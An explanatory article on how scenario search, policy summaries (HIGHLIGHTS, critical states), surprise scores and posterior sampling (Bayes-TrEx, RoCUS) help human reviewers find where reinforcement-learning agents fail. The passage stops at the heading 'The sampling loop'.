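# Searching for scenarios that show human reviewers where an AI agent fails or behaves unexpectedly

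## Why watching an agent's ordinary behavior is not enough

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include programs that play video games, robots, simulated drivers, and language models that work through a task with files and tools. Before people rely on an agent, a reviewer, who may or may not be an expert, usually has to look at how it behaves and decide whether to use it, how closely to supervise it, or which of two versions to pick. The obvious way to do this is to watch the agent work for a while. Scenario search is an alternative, or at least a supplement, in which a program tries the agent in many different situations and shows the reviewer the ones where it fails or does something unexpected.

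Nobody can check every situation by hand. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) points out that a self-driving car's decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and many other factors, and that even a very experienced driver has probably never considered many of the combinations, such as a tire exploding on a nearby car. Overall statistics don't help much either. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) notes that a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations the car can't handle.

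Suppose a robot carries parcels between the rooms of an office. Its state at any moment is the situation of the robot and its surroundings, including where it is, which doors are open, and where people are walking. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A rollout runs the policy from a starting state until the parcel arrives or the robot gets stuck, and the record of every state and action along the way is a trajectory. Most rollouts take place in a simulator, a program that computes the next state after each action, because a simulated robot can fall down the stairs without causing damage.

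A scenario is the full setting of a run, including the starting room, the furniture, and the people and their routes. The deployment distribution is how often each scenario will come up in the building where the robot will work. For example, most deliveries might start in the mail room, and one in a thousand might cross a wet floor.

### Summaries of ordinary runs

A reviewer can't watch a month of deliveries in one afternoon, so researchers have looked for ways to shorten the recording. A passive summary is a selection of clips or states from the agent's ordinary runs, with no change to the environment. The crudest version is the first few minutes of the recording. Random clips are a bit better and have the advantage of showing common situations about as often as they actually occur. But they waste most of the reviewer's time, because in most states the agent's next action makes very little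 difference.

Huang and colleagues start from that last observation. A car drifting slightly to the left hardly matters on an empty highway, but it matters a lot when the car in front brakes hard. They call a state critical if the policy strongly favors a small set of actions in it, and they give two ways to find such states.

One way to identify critical states is to measure entropy, which is how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. Entropy is low when nearly all of the probability is on one action, so states with entropy below some threshold count as critical. This only makes sense if training has rewarded the policy for acting randomly wherever the choice is unimportant. Otherwise the policy may be nearly deterministic everywhere, which would make every state look critical.

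The other way to identify critical states uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. A state is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable. To build a summary, they ran each policy for 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10% of states, grouped those into ten clusters of similar states, and showed people the most critical state from each cluster.

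Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use a closely related measure, which they call importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), where the maximum and minimum run over the actions a.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the top of a staircase. Turning left has a Q-value of 9, turning right 8, backing up 7, and driving forward −50. The importance of the state is 9 − (−50) = 59. Huang and colleagues' measure gives only 15.5, because the three safe actions raise the average. In the middle of an empty room, all four values might be between 9 and 10, and both measures would be below 1.

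The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a short list of the most important states so far. A new state replaces the least important one on the list if it is more important. Each state is saved with a clip of the moments around it, because a viewer can learn very little from a single frame of a robot near a staircase. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each, with a minimum gap between clips to prevent overlap.

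An agent's most important states may all look alike, in which case a HIGHLIGHTS summary could show five clips of the same staircase. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already on the list. A moderately important state at a doorway can then stay on the list because it isn't compared with the more important states on the stairs. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a study of written policy summaries, still used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline.

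These summaries convey an agent's typical strategy with little effort. Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time, and the agents averaged about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. They showed 40 people pairs of summaries, asked which agent they would like to play on their behalf, and paid ten cents for each right answer. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips from the recording, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips misled people comparing the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game and so looked reckless. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on plain HIGHLIGHTS for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. Some participants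 explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent.

Huang and colleagues got a similar result with simulated highway driving. They trained two policies that crashed at almost the same rate, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw either critical states, random states or a one-minute rollout, then said how likely they would be to take the wheel in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical states said they would be significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy. They also rated it as less trustworthy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

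So a good choice of clips beats a poor one. But both methods choose from recordings of ordinary runs, and here the trouble starts.

### What the recordings leave out

Suppose the delivery robot does something alarming, such as trying to squeeze past a person in a doorway, in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The chance that none of 100 independent random runs includes this behavior is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so a reviewer who watches 100 complete runs has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. For 50 runs, the number Amir and Amir simulated, the chance is 4.9%. The reviewer would need to watch roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

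A robot that makes 200 deliveries a day will do this about once every five days. The people in the office will soon see it, but the reviewer who approved the robot probably never did.

HIGHLIGHTS can help reviewers find the doorway incident, but only if the recordings already contain it. In that case, the Q-values there may well be far apart, and the algorithm may put the incident at the top of the list.

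More recording would eventually capture behavior that is merely rare, but it doesn't help with a condition that never occurs in the recorded runs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid of four rooms in which the agent always starts training in the top-left one. A well-trained agent takes almost the same route to the goal every time, so it never enters the top-right room. If its users later start it there, no clip from the training runs shows what it does. Recordings of the delivery robot have the same gap if engineers made them only on weekdays and the cleaners move the furniture on Saturdays.

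Importance and critical states both depend on the agent's own estimates, so the agent's mistakes carry over into the summary. Suppose the robot has never learned that glass doors are solid, and its Q-values in front of one are about the same for every action. The state's importance is then close to zero, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the state the reviewer most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognize states that people would consider important.

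Huang and colleagues hoped that reviewers would notice the gap anyway. In their scheme, a reviewer who sees no red light among a car's critical states should start to worry. They tested the idea on 72 people with the video game Pong, using sets of critical states that they had built by hand. When a set contained a plainly wrong action, trust dropped sharply. When a set only lacked a critical state that should have been there, people's ratings were not significantly lower than for a correct set, though people leaned slightly toward taking control more often. Pong is a simple game, and people may give a policy more benefit of the doubt there than they would on a road. Still, it seems a lot to ask reviewers to react to something that isn't on the screen.

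### The parts of a search

The alternative is to change the situations the agent faces. A searched scenario is one that a program found by looking for a chosen result, whether or not the scenario would have come up in ordinary operation. Engineers have long tested aircraft and cars this way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) breaks the work into steps: state the property that the system should have, define a measure of how close a run comes to violating it, choose a search algorithm, and run it until it finds a violation or has covered enough of the possibilities. When the purpose is to show behavior to people, it's convenient to divide a search into four parts.

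The first is a space of scenarios, meaning everything the search can vary. For the delivery robot, this might be the starting room, the position of each chair and the path of one pedestrian. Such spaces get big quickly. A pedestrian who can step left, step right or stand still at each of 60 moments has 3^60 possible paths, which is more than 10^28. Corso and colleagues warn that random trial and error in such a space can be inefficient or hopeless when failures are rare.

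A search also needs a score, a number to raise or match. Searches for collisions often use the shortest distance between the robot and the pedestrian during a run, with smaller distances scoring higher. Unlike a record of "crash" or "no crash," this score separates near misses from safer runs. If the robot passes 10 centimeters from a person in one run and two meters away in another, the first is a better place to keep searching. A score can also reward surprising behavior that doesn't involve a crash.

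The search also needs a procedure for proposing new scenarios. Sampling draws scenarios from a probability distribution, scores the resulting runs, and passes on those that match the behavior the reviewer asked about. Optimization changes scenarios bit by bit and keeps the changes that raise the score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions one method that uses an evolutionary algorithm to alter the starting state and get a varied set of runs. State editing looks for the smallest change to a real state that makes the agent act differently, then shows the original next to the edited version, called a counterfactual state.

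Any procedure that writes states directly into the simulator can produce impossible ones, such as a robot inside a wall. A reachable state is one the agent could get to through valid actions in the real environment. Frost and colleagues stay within reachable states by using a separate exploring policy to bring the agent to an unusual state through valid actions. The agent's own policy then takes over.

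The last part is presenting the scenarios to people, which is easy to neglect. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that viewers of highlight clips sometimes couldn't tell which behavior a clip was meant to show. Viewers can also misjudge how often a behavior occurs. Five clips of a robot hitting people make it look as if the robot does so constantly, even if the search went through a million scenarios to find them. Amir and Amir wanted summaries to tell viewers how likely each state is, so that people wouldn't give single events too much or too little weight. This is even more necessary when a program has searched specifically for those events.

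### What the reviewer is supposed to learn

The aim is to improve the reviewer's mental model, their working picture of what the agent does and when. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines a mental model as a user's understanding of the system. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good one lets people predict the system, simulate it in their heads, and know its limits. But Amir and colleagues cite earlier research in which users' mental models of systems were incomplete and unstable, and people often confused one system with another.

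Asking reviewers whether they understand an agent is a poor test of whether they do. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiments, people's confidence did not reliably rise with their accuracy. In one comparison, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their answers. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary may think it sufficient because they don't know what it left out. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do after an explanation as well as what they report feeling.

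The most direct measure is to have people predict the agent's actions. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, show people a robot in some state and ask, "What do you think the robot will do in this scenario?" The answers are easy to score, but people can sometimes guess correctly. Gyevnar and Towers add that a single next action reveals little about a task that takes thousands of them. Frost and colleagues use longer stretches of behavior, having participants watch the beginning of a run and pick the agent's true continuation from three videos.

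In another task from Frost and colleagues, people see a starting situation and predict whether the agent will reach its goal. Both tasks take place in a room where the agent did not start during training, so people can't do well just by memorizing its usual route.

Finally, a reviewer can try to diagnose a flaw that the researchers planted. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Olson and colleagues with an agent that played Space Invaders but couldn't see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they looked at counterfactual states. Rachum and colleagues want to go further and score explanations by whether they help someone repair the agent. They propose having a language model do the repairs because it costs far less than recruiting people, though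 they concede that what helps a language model fix a bug may not help a human.

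## How a search decides which scenarios are worth showing

A search finds only what its score rewards, so someone has to decide what makes a scenario worth a reviewer's time. The score could reward failure, where the agent breaks a stated requirement such as "never touch a person"; surprise, where the agent departs from what the reviewer expected; or informativeness, where seeing the scenario helps the reviewer predict the agent better. The three often occur together. A delivery robot that drives into a glass door has failed, surprised most people, and taught them something about how it handles glass. But a scenario can also meet one criterion without meeting the others, so a search for one can miss scenarios that meet the others.

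Suppose the reviewer already knows that the robot gets stuck on the thick rug in the lobby. A search for failures will keep finding scenarios where it gets stuck there. These are real failures, but by the tenth clip the reviewer isn't surprised and isn't learning anything new.

In the opposite case, an agent does something unexpected because it's better. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) simulates an agent crossing a room with a pit. A simulated observer assigns a higher chance of slipping near the pit, although the agent's footing is actually the same everywhere, so it predicts a detour. The agent instead takes the shortest path, past the edge. That path averaged a reward of 97.5, against 95.5 for a version of the agent that learned to take the detour. A search for failures would never return this run, even though a human supervisor might well hit the emergency stop on seeing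 it.

A scenario can also be informative when the agent breaks no rule and does nothing surprising. Suppose the reviewer can't tell whether the delivery robot takes the nearest parcel first or the most urgent one. A run with the nearest parcel on the left and the most urgent one on the right will probably show which.

### Putting a number on surprise

Let p be the probability that the reviewer gave, before watching, to the action that the agent then took. The surprise of that action is

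surprise = −ln p,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the reviewer gave the action a 5% chance, its surprise is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the reviewer gave it 80%, the surprise is about 0.22. An action the reviewer was certain of scores zero. This is Shannon surprise, one of 18 definitions that Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare.

The logarithm is convenient because it lets a search add up the surprise of each step in a run instead of multiplying probabilities. But a search that ranks runs by total surprise tends to favor long, uneventful ones. Fourteen actions in a row that each had an 80% chance add up to a surprise of 3.1, slightly more than a single action with a 5% chance. Scoring each run by its most surprising action avoids this, though it ignores behavior that is only slightly odd at every step.

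A deeper problem is that unlikely and unexpected aren't quite the same, as *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) points out. Suppose the robot picks at random among 20 equally good routes, and the reviewer knows this. Each route has a 5% chance of being picked and so scores 3.0, but the reviewer learns nothing from seeing the robot take it.

Bayesian surprise handles this case better because it measures how far an observation moves someone's beliefs. If b(h) is the probability the reviewer gave to hypothesis h beforehand and b′(h) is the probability afterward, Bayesian surprise is the sum of b(h) × ln(b(h)/b′(h)) over all the hypotheses. For the 20 routes, it is zero. For the two parcels, suppose the reviewer starts at 50–50 between nearest-first and urgent-first. A nearest-first robot would turn left 90% of the time, and an urgent-first robot 10% of the time. If the robot turns left, the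 Shannon surprise is only 0.69, because the reviewer had given this a 50% chance. But the reviewer is now 90% confident in nearest-first, so the Bayesian surprise is 0.51.

Even Bayesian surprise doesn't exactly measure informativeness, because a reviewer's beliefs can change for the worse. If the robot actually puts urgent parcels first and turned left by a one-in-ten fluke, the Bayesian surprise is still 0.51, but the reviewer predicts the robot's behavior less accurately than before. To measure informativeness properly, a program has to compare the reviewer's predictions with what the agent does.

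All of these scores need the reviewer's expectations as an input. The two main ways to get those expectations are to ask people to write them down or to build a model that predicts them.

### Expectations written down as tests

CHECKLIST began as a way to test language software. A tester might specify that negating a positive sentence should make the program classify it as negative, and generate thousands of sentences to test whether it does. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to planning-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the results of actions and looks ahead before choosing one.

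Lam and colleagues' agent plays Tug-of-War, a two-player strategy game with two lanes, where each player has a base at the end of each lane. Every 30 seconds the players buy buildings, which produce soldiers that march and fight on their own. Before each purchase, the agent looks two rounds ahead by building a search tree, a branching set of possible purchases by both sides and the situations they would lead to. It relies on three learned parts: one predicts the next situation, one ranks the possible purchases, and one estimates the chance of winning. A standard algorithm then combines the results, assuming the opponent plays its best reply. Lam and colleagues reason that, since this algorithm is sound, any mistakes must come from the learned parts. People can check those parts' predictions one at a time without following the whole calculation.

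A reviewer writes a rule describing something that should never, or almost never, appear in the tree. A static state rule covers a single predicted situation, such as that soldiers of some type can't be on the field if no building produces them. A transition rule compares one situation with the next. For example, a base's health can never go up. A symmetry rule swaps the two lanes or the two players and checks that the agent's predictions swap too. The software turns each rule into a database query and highlights the violations. Static state and transition rules check only situations that the agent considered during recorded games. Symmetry rules create situations that weren't in the recordings, so they come closest to scenario search.

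The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a set of other agents, and its developers picked one game that it lost. The trees from that game contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, more than a quarter, the enemy's top base gained a nontrivial amount of health, which is impossible in the game. Another rule found 663 predicted situations with a type of soldier that the agent had no buildings to produce, and 611 of those came from its last decision. The developers suspect that it had too little experience with these soldiers because it rarely bought them. The agent's win rate would not have revealed these errors, though it's not clear that they caused the loss, since a wrong prediction only matters if it changes which purchase looks best.

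Lam and colleagues also gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a half-hour tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules in the rest of the two-hour session. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that are usually true. The other 16 rested on a misunderstanding, so a violation would reveal the reviewer's mistake rather than a flaw in the agent. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than variations on tutorial examples. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about whether values stayed in range, while another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the 15 kinds of violation that the researchers identified.

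This is decent evidence that people can write such tests quickly, but without a comparison group, it doesn't show whether they find more flaws this way than by watching games. The method also requires an agent that plans over situations people can read, which rules out agents that plan in their own internal code. And it only covers expectations that people can put into words in advance. Few people would think to write "the robot shouldn't drive down the hallway backward" before seeing a robot do it.

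### Expectations predicted by a model of the reviewer

A program might be able to infer what people expect when they can't list it all themselves. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compares two theories of how people generalize from a few examples of an agent's behavior. Some people may infer the agent's goals and then predict what an agent with those goals would do, which corresponds to inverse reinforcement learning. Others may imitate, predicting the same action as in the most similar example they have seen. Given either theory, a program can choose the examples from which a simulated person would best reconstruct the whole policy.

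The researchers tried this in a grid of colored tiles, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment. Examples generally worked best when the program had chosen them using the right theory of the simulated person. With one pair of summaries for the tile grid, a simulated goal-inferrer predicted 91% of unseen actions correctly from examples chosen for goal-inferrers, but only 20% from examples chosen for imitators, which is no better than guessing. How much the wrong theory matters depends on the task. In a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), the same researchers found some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV treatment that worked fairly well under either theory, but none for the tile grid.

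The results with real people were less clear-cut. Lage and colleagues showed 147 online participants a summary and had them predict the agent's actions in nine new states. In the HIV task, 78% described something like imitation, and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants got 45% right with examples chosen for imitators and 33% with examples chosen for goal-inferrers, where guessing would give 25%. In the tile grid, the choice of examples made no difference (38% against 37%), but participants who described inferring goals got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. The groups were small and people described their reasoning afterward, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. Still, people clearly used different methods on the same task, so a program that assumes all users reason the same way will be wrong about some of them.

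AI Teacher, which Qian and Unhelkar (2022) present in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, models a user's beliefs explicitly. It starts with a list of candidate policies that the user might have in mind. Someone watching a rescue robot might think that it does the closest task first, or that it picks up the patient first because it's driving an ambulance. Each candidate e has a probability b(e). When the user sees the robot take action a in state s, the program updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

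b′(e) ∝ πₑ(a | s) × b(e),

where πₑ(a | s) is the probability of that action under candidate e. Candidates that fit the example gain weight, and the others lose it. AI Teacher then looks several examples ahead for a sequence that will most increase the share of states in which the user predicts the robot correctly. This is informativeness in almost exactly the sense above. The same beliefs could also supply a surprise score, since averaging πₑ(a | s) over the candidates, weighted by b(e), gives the p in the formula.

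The choice of scenarios depends on the list of candidate reward functions. Qian and Unhelkar generated 24 to 32 candidates for each robot by shuffling the weights in its reward function, and a real person's idea of the robot's goals may not be among them. In their study, 24 people learned about three simulated robots from 25 examples each, which were chosen by an algorithm, requested by the participants, or a mix of both. Test scores did not differ significantly between these methods, and people who requested all their own examples did about as well as those who also got examples from AI Teacher. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that users may be better than the model at identifying what they don't know.

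The study also shows that the size of a task is a poor predictor of how much it confuses people. Many participants struggled most with a navigation robot that had only 400 possible states, and found a recycling robot with about 80,000 states much easier. This is probably because the navigation robot sometimes drove backward.

Qian and colleagues later tried to measure each user's beliefs with short quizzes. They described a robot's goal to 33 people, asked each of them 12 questions about what it would do, and had the program infer which candidate policy the person had in mind. In a rescue task, the program identified the exact policy for 12 people and a nearly identical one for another 7. In a navigation task, it identified the exact policy for only 2 people and a nearly identical one for another 12. The navigation results were worse partly because people's answers agreed with the goal they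 had just read about only half the time, so many may not have formed the belief the program was meant to infer.

In Gong and Zhang's method, which uses no candidate lists, people see pairs of short clips and pick the one closer to what they expected. The method then fits a function u to their choices. If a person's choices follow the model Gong and Zhang assume, u is the log of the probability the person gives to the action plus the log of the probability they give to what happens next. This is the surprise formula with the sign flipped and the outcome included as well as the action. If one clip has a total u of −0.22 and another has −3.0, the model predicts that the person will pick the first as more expected about 94% of the time.

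Including the outcome matters because people can misjudge the world as well as the agent. In a driving study, 12 of 14 participants expected a car to slow down effectively when it braked on a sleety road. Suppose someone thinks the car has an 80% chance of braking and, if it brakes, a 5% chance of sliding. If it brakes and slides, the total surprise is about 3.2, nearly all from misjudging the ice. A reviewer should probably see that clip, but it shows little about how the agent makes decisions.

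Lage and colleagues' method and AI Teacher choose examples for teaching, and Gong and Zhang's method changes the agent's behavior so that it surprises people less. None of them searches for scenarios, but a search could use the same models to look for scenarios with low u. It would depend heavily on the models' accuracy, and Gong and Zhang report that their learned function was too uncertain to guide an agent well on its own. A search that maximizes predicted surprise would also tend to find the scenarios where the prediction is most wrong.

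### Whose surprise?

Suppose an engineer who built the delivery robot gives it an 80% chance of backing out of an elevator, because its sensors work equally well in both directions. An office manager gives the same action 5%. The clip scores 0.22 for the engineer and 3.0 for the manager. A search based on the engineer's expectations will discard the clip, which the manager needs to see before people start stepping out of the elevator behind the robot, while one based on the manager's will waste the engineer's time on behavior that everyone on the team already knows about. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) argues for personalizing explanations of an agent's decisions, and much the same reasoning supports personalizing searches.

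Scores also become outdated. Once the manager has watched the robot back out of one elevator, the probability might rise from 5% to 60%, and the next such clip scores only 0.51. A list of the ten most surprising clips, ranked before the manager has seen any, may therefore contain one surprise and nine repeats. AI Teacher's updates are designed for this problem. Gong and Zhang assume that people's mistaken beliefs don't easily change as they watch, which is reasonable for a stubborn bias but not for a belief that a single clip can correct.

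### Why most methods use substitutes

Asking people is slow. If a search tries 10,000 scenarios and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to make a prediction for each, that's about 83 hours of work. So most methods use numbers that a computer can calculate without anyone's help, usually the agent's value estimates, its uncertainty, or the diversity of its behavior. (RoCUS, a sampling method, takes another way out by letting the reviewer name a measurable behavior to look for.)

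The importance score from HIGHLIGHTS is a value-based substitute, and methods that synthesize situations with generative models can also target particular value estimates. Qian and Unhelkar note that importance depends only on the task and the agent, so it's the same for every user. The top of the staircase scores high even though the delivery robot turns away from the stairs, as everyone expects. The robot startles people when it drives backward in an empty hallway, but that hallway scores close to zero.

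Uncertainty has a similar problem because it describes the agent's policy, not the reviewer's expectations. A robot evenly split between two equally good ways around a table has high entropy, even though the choice doesn't matter, while one heading for a glass door with complete confidence has very low entropy. Huang and colleagues' criterion for critical states favors low entropy, so it could select the glass door case, but it would also select every sensible stop at a red light.

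Diversity scores, such as the one REACT uses to evolve starting states, reward runs that differ from one another, which keeps a search from returning the same scenario ten times. But a robot can take ten very different routes that are all ordinary. A run in which it fails to slow down near a child may also follow almost the same path as a safe run, so if the score is based on the shape of the path, the two will score as near duplicates.

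A practical compromise is to use a score that takes little compute to cut 10,000 scenarios to perhaps 50, then have the reviewer predict what the agent will do in each before watching it. At 30 seconds each, the predictions take 25 minutes, and the resulting surprise scores measure how much the agent surprises the person who has to make the decision.

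## Sampling likely scenarios that show a chosen behavior

If a reviewer can name a measurable behavior, such as swerving or jerky motion, a program can search for it without a model of anyone's expectations. The program can run the agent in many scenarios, measure the behavior in each one, and show the reviewer the scenarios with the most of it. But the most extreme runs tend to come from the strangest scenarios. Posterior sampling, a technique from Bayesian statistics, looks for scenarios that show the behavior and are also reasonably likely to occur.

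### Bayes-TrEx and image classifiers

The idea began with image classifiers, programs that give each possible label for a picture a probability. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, use the example of a classifier that tells corgis from loaves of bread. To see where it draws the line, someone might want pictures that it rates as 50% corgi and 50% bread. It's easy to make one by altering the pixels of any picture until the output is right, but the result probably won't look like anything a person would photograph. Booth and colleagues instead sample pictures from a probability distribution:

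p(x | f(x) = c) ∝ p(x) × p(f(x) = c | x).

Here x is a picture, f(x) is the classifier's output, c is the confidence that the user asked for, and ∝ means "is proportional to." The prior, p(x), is how common pictures like x are. The last term is 1 if the output is exactly c and 0 otherwise. The left side is the posterior, the distribution of pictures that produce the output c.

The usual way to sample from such a distribution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes small random steps through the possible pictures and spends more time where the probability is higher. This doesn't work here, because hardly any picture gets a rating of exactly 50%, so the posterior is zero almost everywhere. If the chain starts from an ordinary picture, the nearby pictures also have zero probability, and nothing guides it toward the pictures rated 50%.

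Booth and colleagues get around this by also accepting outputs close to the target. They replace the all-or-nothing term with a bell curve, so that a picture's weight is

p(x) × exp(−(f(x) − c)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how much error to tolerate. They used σ = 0.05. If the target is 100% confidence, a picture rated at 95% keeps 61% of the weight it would have had with a perfect match, and one rated at 80% keeps 0.03%. Every step toward the target now raises the weight, so the chain has something to follow. A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the true posterior but makes them harder to find, while a very large σ just returns ordinary pictures.

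They tested this on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. The chain changes details in a scene's description, such as an object's position or color, and a program then draws the picture. To find confident mistakes, they leave one kind of shape out of the prior. If no scene contains a sphere, any confident report of one by the classifier is wrong, so nobody has to label the pictures.

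One scene contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained exactly one sphere. A saliency map, which shows the parts of a picture that most affect the output, highlighted a small red cylinder. When Booth and colleagues removed that cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. This is better evidence than the map alone because they tested the cylinder's effect by changing the scene.

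The standard test images would have shown much less than the sampler did. The 15,000 CLEVR test images included between 0 and 15 confident mistakes for each target label. They included none for "two cylinders," though the sampler found some. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 84 of 10,000 test images looked like confident mistakes, but in 60 of those the classifier was right and the label was wrong.

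Sampling for one behavior can also change which of two models looks better. Booth and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a version adapted to a new style of digits. The adapted version was more accurate overall, at 71% against 61%. But on sampled images that each classifier was highly confident about, the adapted version got 72% right and the original got 80%. This comparison used only ten hand-labeled images per digit for each classifier, so the gap could easily be smaller or larger. The result is still a good reason to look further before trusting the adapted version's confidence.

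A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. When a generative model supplied sharp, realistic digits, the sampler rarely found any that were ambiguous to the classifier. Either the sampler was getting stuck or few such digits existed. To check, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to be ambiguous between two labels for every digit, and the same sampler then succeeded for all ten pairs of labels they tried. They concluded that the original classifier was rarely ambiguous on sharp images. Few users will run such a check, and Booth and colleagues worry that people who see no bad examples may develop "inordinate trust" in a model.

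### From pictures to whole runs

*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) applies the same method to robot controllers, the programs that choose a robot's movements. A controller makes hundreds of decisions in a row, whereas an image classifier makes one per picture. The user supplies a simulator and a prior π(t) over scenarios t, which should match the deployment distribution. Running the controller in a scenario produces a trajectory τ, and a behavior function b(τ, t), also supplied by the user, turns the run into a number.

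Most of the behaviors RoCUS defines are averages along the robot's path, such as its speed, its distance from the nearest obstacle, or its jerk, which is how abruptly its acceleration changes. People don't usually train robots for these directly, so a robot rewarded only for reaching a target may move smoothly toward some targets and jerkily toward others. An average can hide a brief collision, though. If the delivery robot brushes against one person in a long, empty hallway, its average distance from obstacles will still look fine. Someone worried about collisions should probably use the smallest distance instead, which RoCUS allows because users can write their own functions.

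RoCUS has two modes. In matching mode, the user gives a target value b*, and a scenario's weight is

π(t) × exp(−(b − b*)² / 2σ²).

Zhou and colleagues motivate the method with a self-driving car that swerves more for farm animals than for pedestrians. The numbers below are invented. On each stretch of road, the car has a 0.1% chance of meeting a farm animal and swerving 3 meters, a 5% chance of meeting a pedestrian and swerving 2 meters, and a 94.9% chance of a clear road, where it drifts by 0.1 meters. The reviewer asks for scenarios in which the car swerves 3 meters.

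With σ = 0.5, the farm animal matches the target exactly, so its weight is its prior, 0.001. The pedestrian misses by 1 meter, so its weight is 0.05 × e⁻², or about 0.0068. The clear road's weight is about 0.00000005. Dividing each by the total gives the share of samples:

| Scenario | Prior | Swerve | Share with σ = 1 | Share with σ = 0.5 | Share with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animal | 0.1% | 3 m | 2% | 13% | 98% |
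| Pedestrian | 5% | 2 m | 67% | 87% | 2% |
| Clear road | 94.9% | 0.1 m | 31% | about 0% | about 0% |

The car and the roads are the same in all three columns. With σ = 0.5, nearly all the samples show pedestrians, who are 50 times as common as farm animals on these roads. With σ = 0.25, the search is stricter about the size of the swerve, and nearly all the samples show farm animals. The two appear equally often in the samples at a σ of about 0.36. With σ = 1, almost a third of the samples show a car driving normally down a clear road.

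The best setting depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for the worst the steering can do should see the farm animal, while someone deciding whether to deploy the car in New York City, where farm animals are rare, will learn more from the pedestrian. But a reviewer who doesn't know σ could conclude from the samples that the car's main problem is with farm animals, when they appeared only because the search was strict about the size of the swerve.

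### Choosing how strict to be

Few people have an intuition for σ, so RoCUS users choose a number α between 0 and 1 instead. The program first runs the controller in randomly drawn scenarios to measure how the behavior usually varies. It then sets σ so that a share α of these runs falls within √3 × σ of the target. The √3 comes from treating the bell curve as a uniform distribution, which has a standard deviation of σ when it extends √3 × σ on each side of its center.

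For example, a user might want road conditions that make a commute take an hour. If 1% of ordinary trips take between 57 and 63 minutes, α = 0.01 gives a σ of 3/√3, or about 1.7 minutes. Measuring in seconds would multiply σ by 60 but leave the samples unchanged. Zhou and colleagues describe α as the approximate "volume" of the posterior. With α = 0.01, the search is about as selective as keeping one ordinary trip in a hundred.

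This is only approximate, and in the car example it can be far off. Both σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 correspond to α = 0.001, because in both cases the band around 3 meters includes only the farm animal. But the farm animal makes up 13% of the samples with σ = 0.5 and 98% with σ = 0.25. Unlike a flat band, a bell curve has tails, so a common scenario just outside the band can supply more samples than everything inside it. Most real behaviors vary more smoothly than this, so α should usually work better, but it's still worth checking how many samples are close to the target.

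The other mode, maximal mode, is for users who want as much of a behavior as possible and have no particular number in mind. RoCUS measures how many standard deviations b₀ a run is above the average, then converts this to

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b₀)),

which is always between 0 and 1. The target is β = 1, and α sets σ much as before. To look for as little of a behavior as possible, the user puts a minus sign in front of it.

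Because β levels off, maximal mode favors extremes less than its name suggests. An average run has a β of 0.5, a run two standard deviations above average has 0.88, and one four above has 0.98. In the car example, the pedestrian's β is 0.986 and the farm animal's is 0.999. With σ = 0.05, the two match almost equally well, so their shares of the samples depend mostly on the prior, and about 98% of the samples are pedestrians. A user who wanted to see the largest swerve would have to set α very low.

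### The sampling loop

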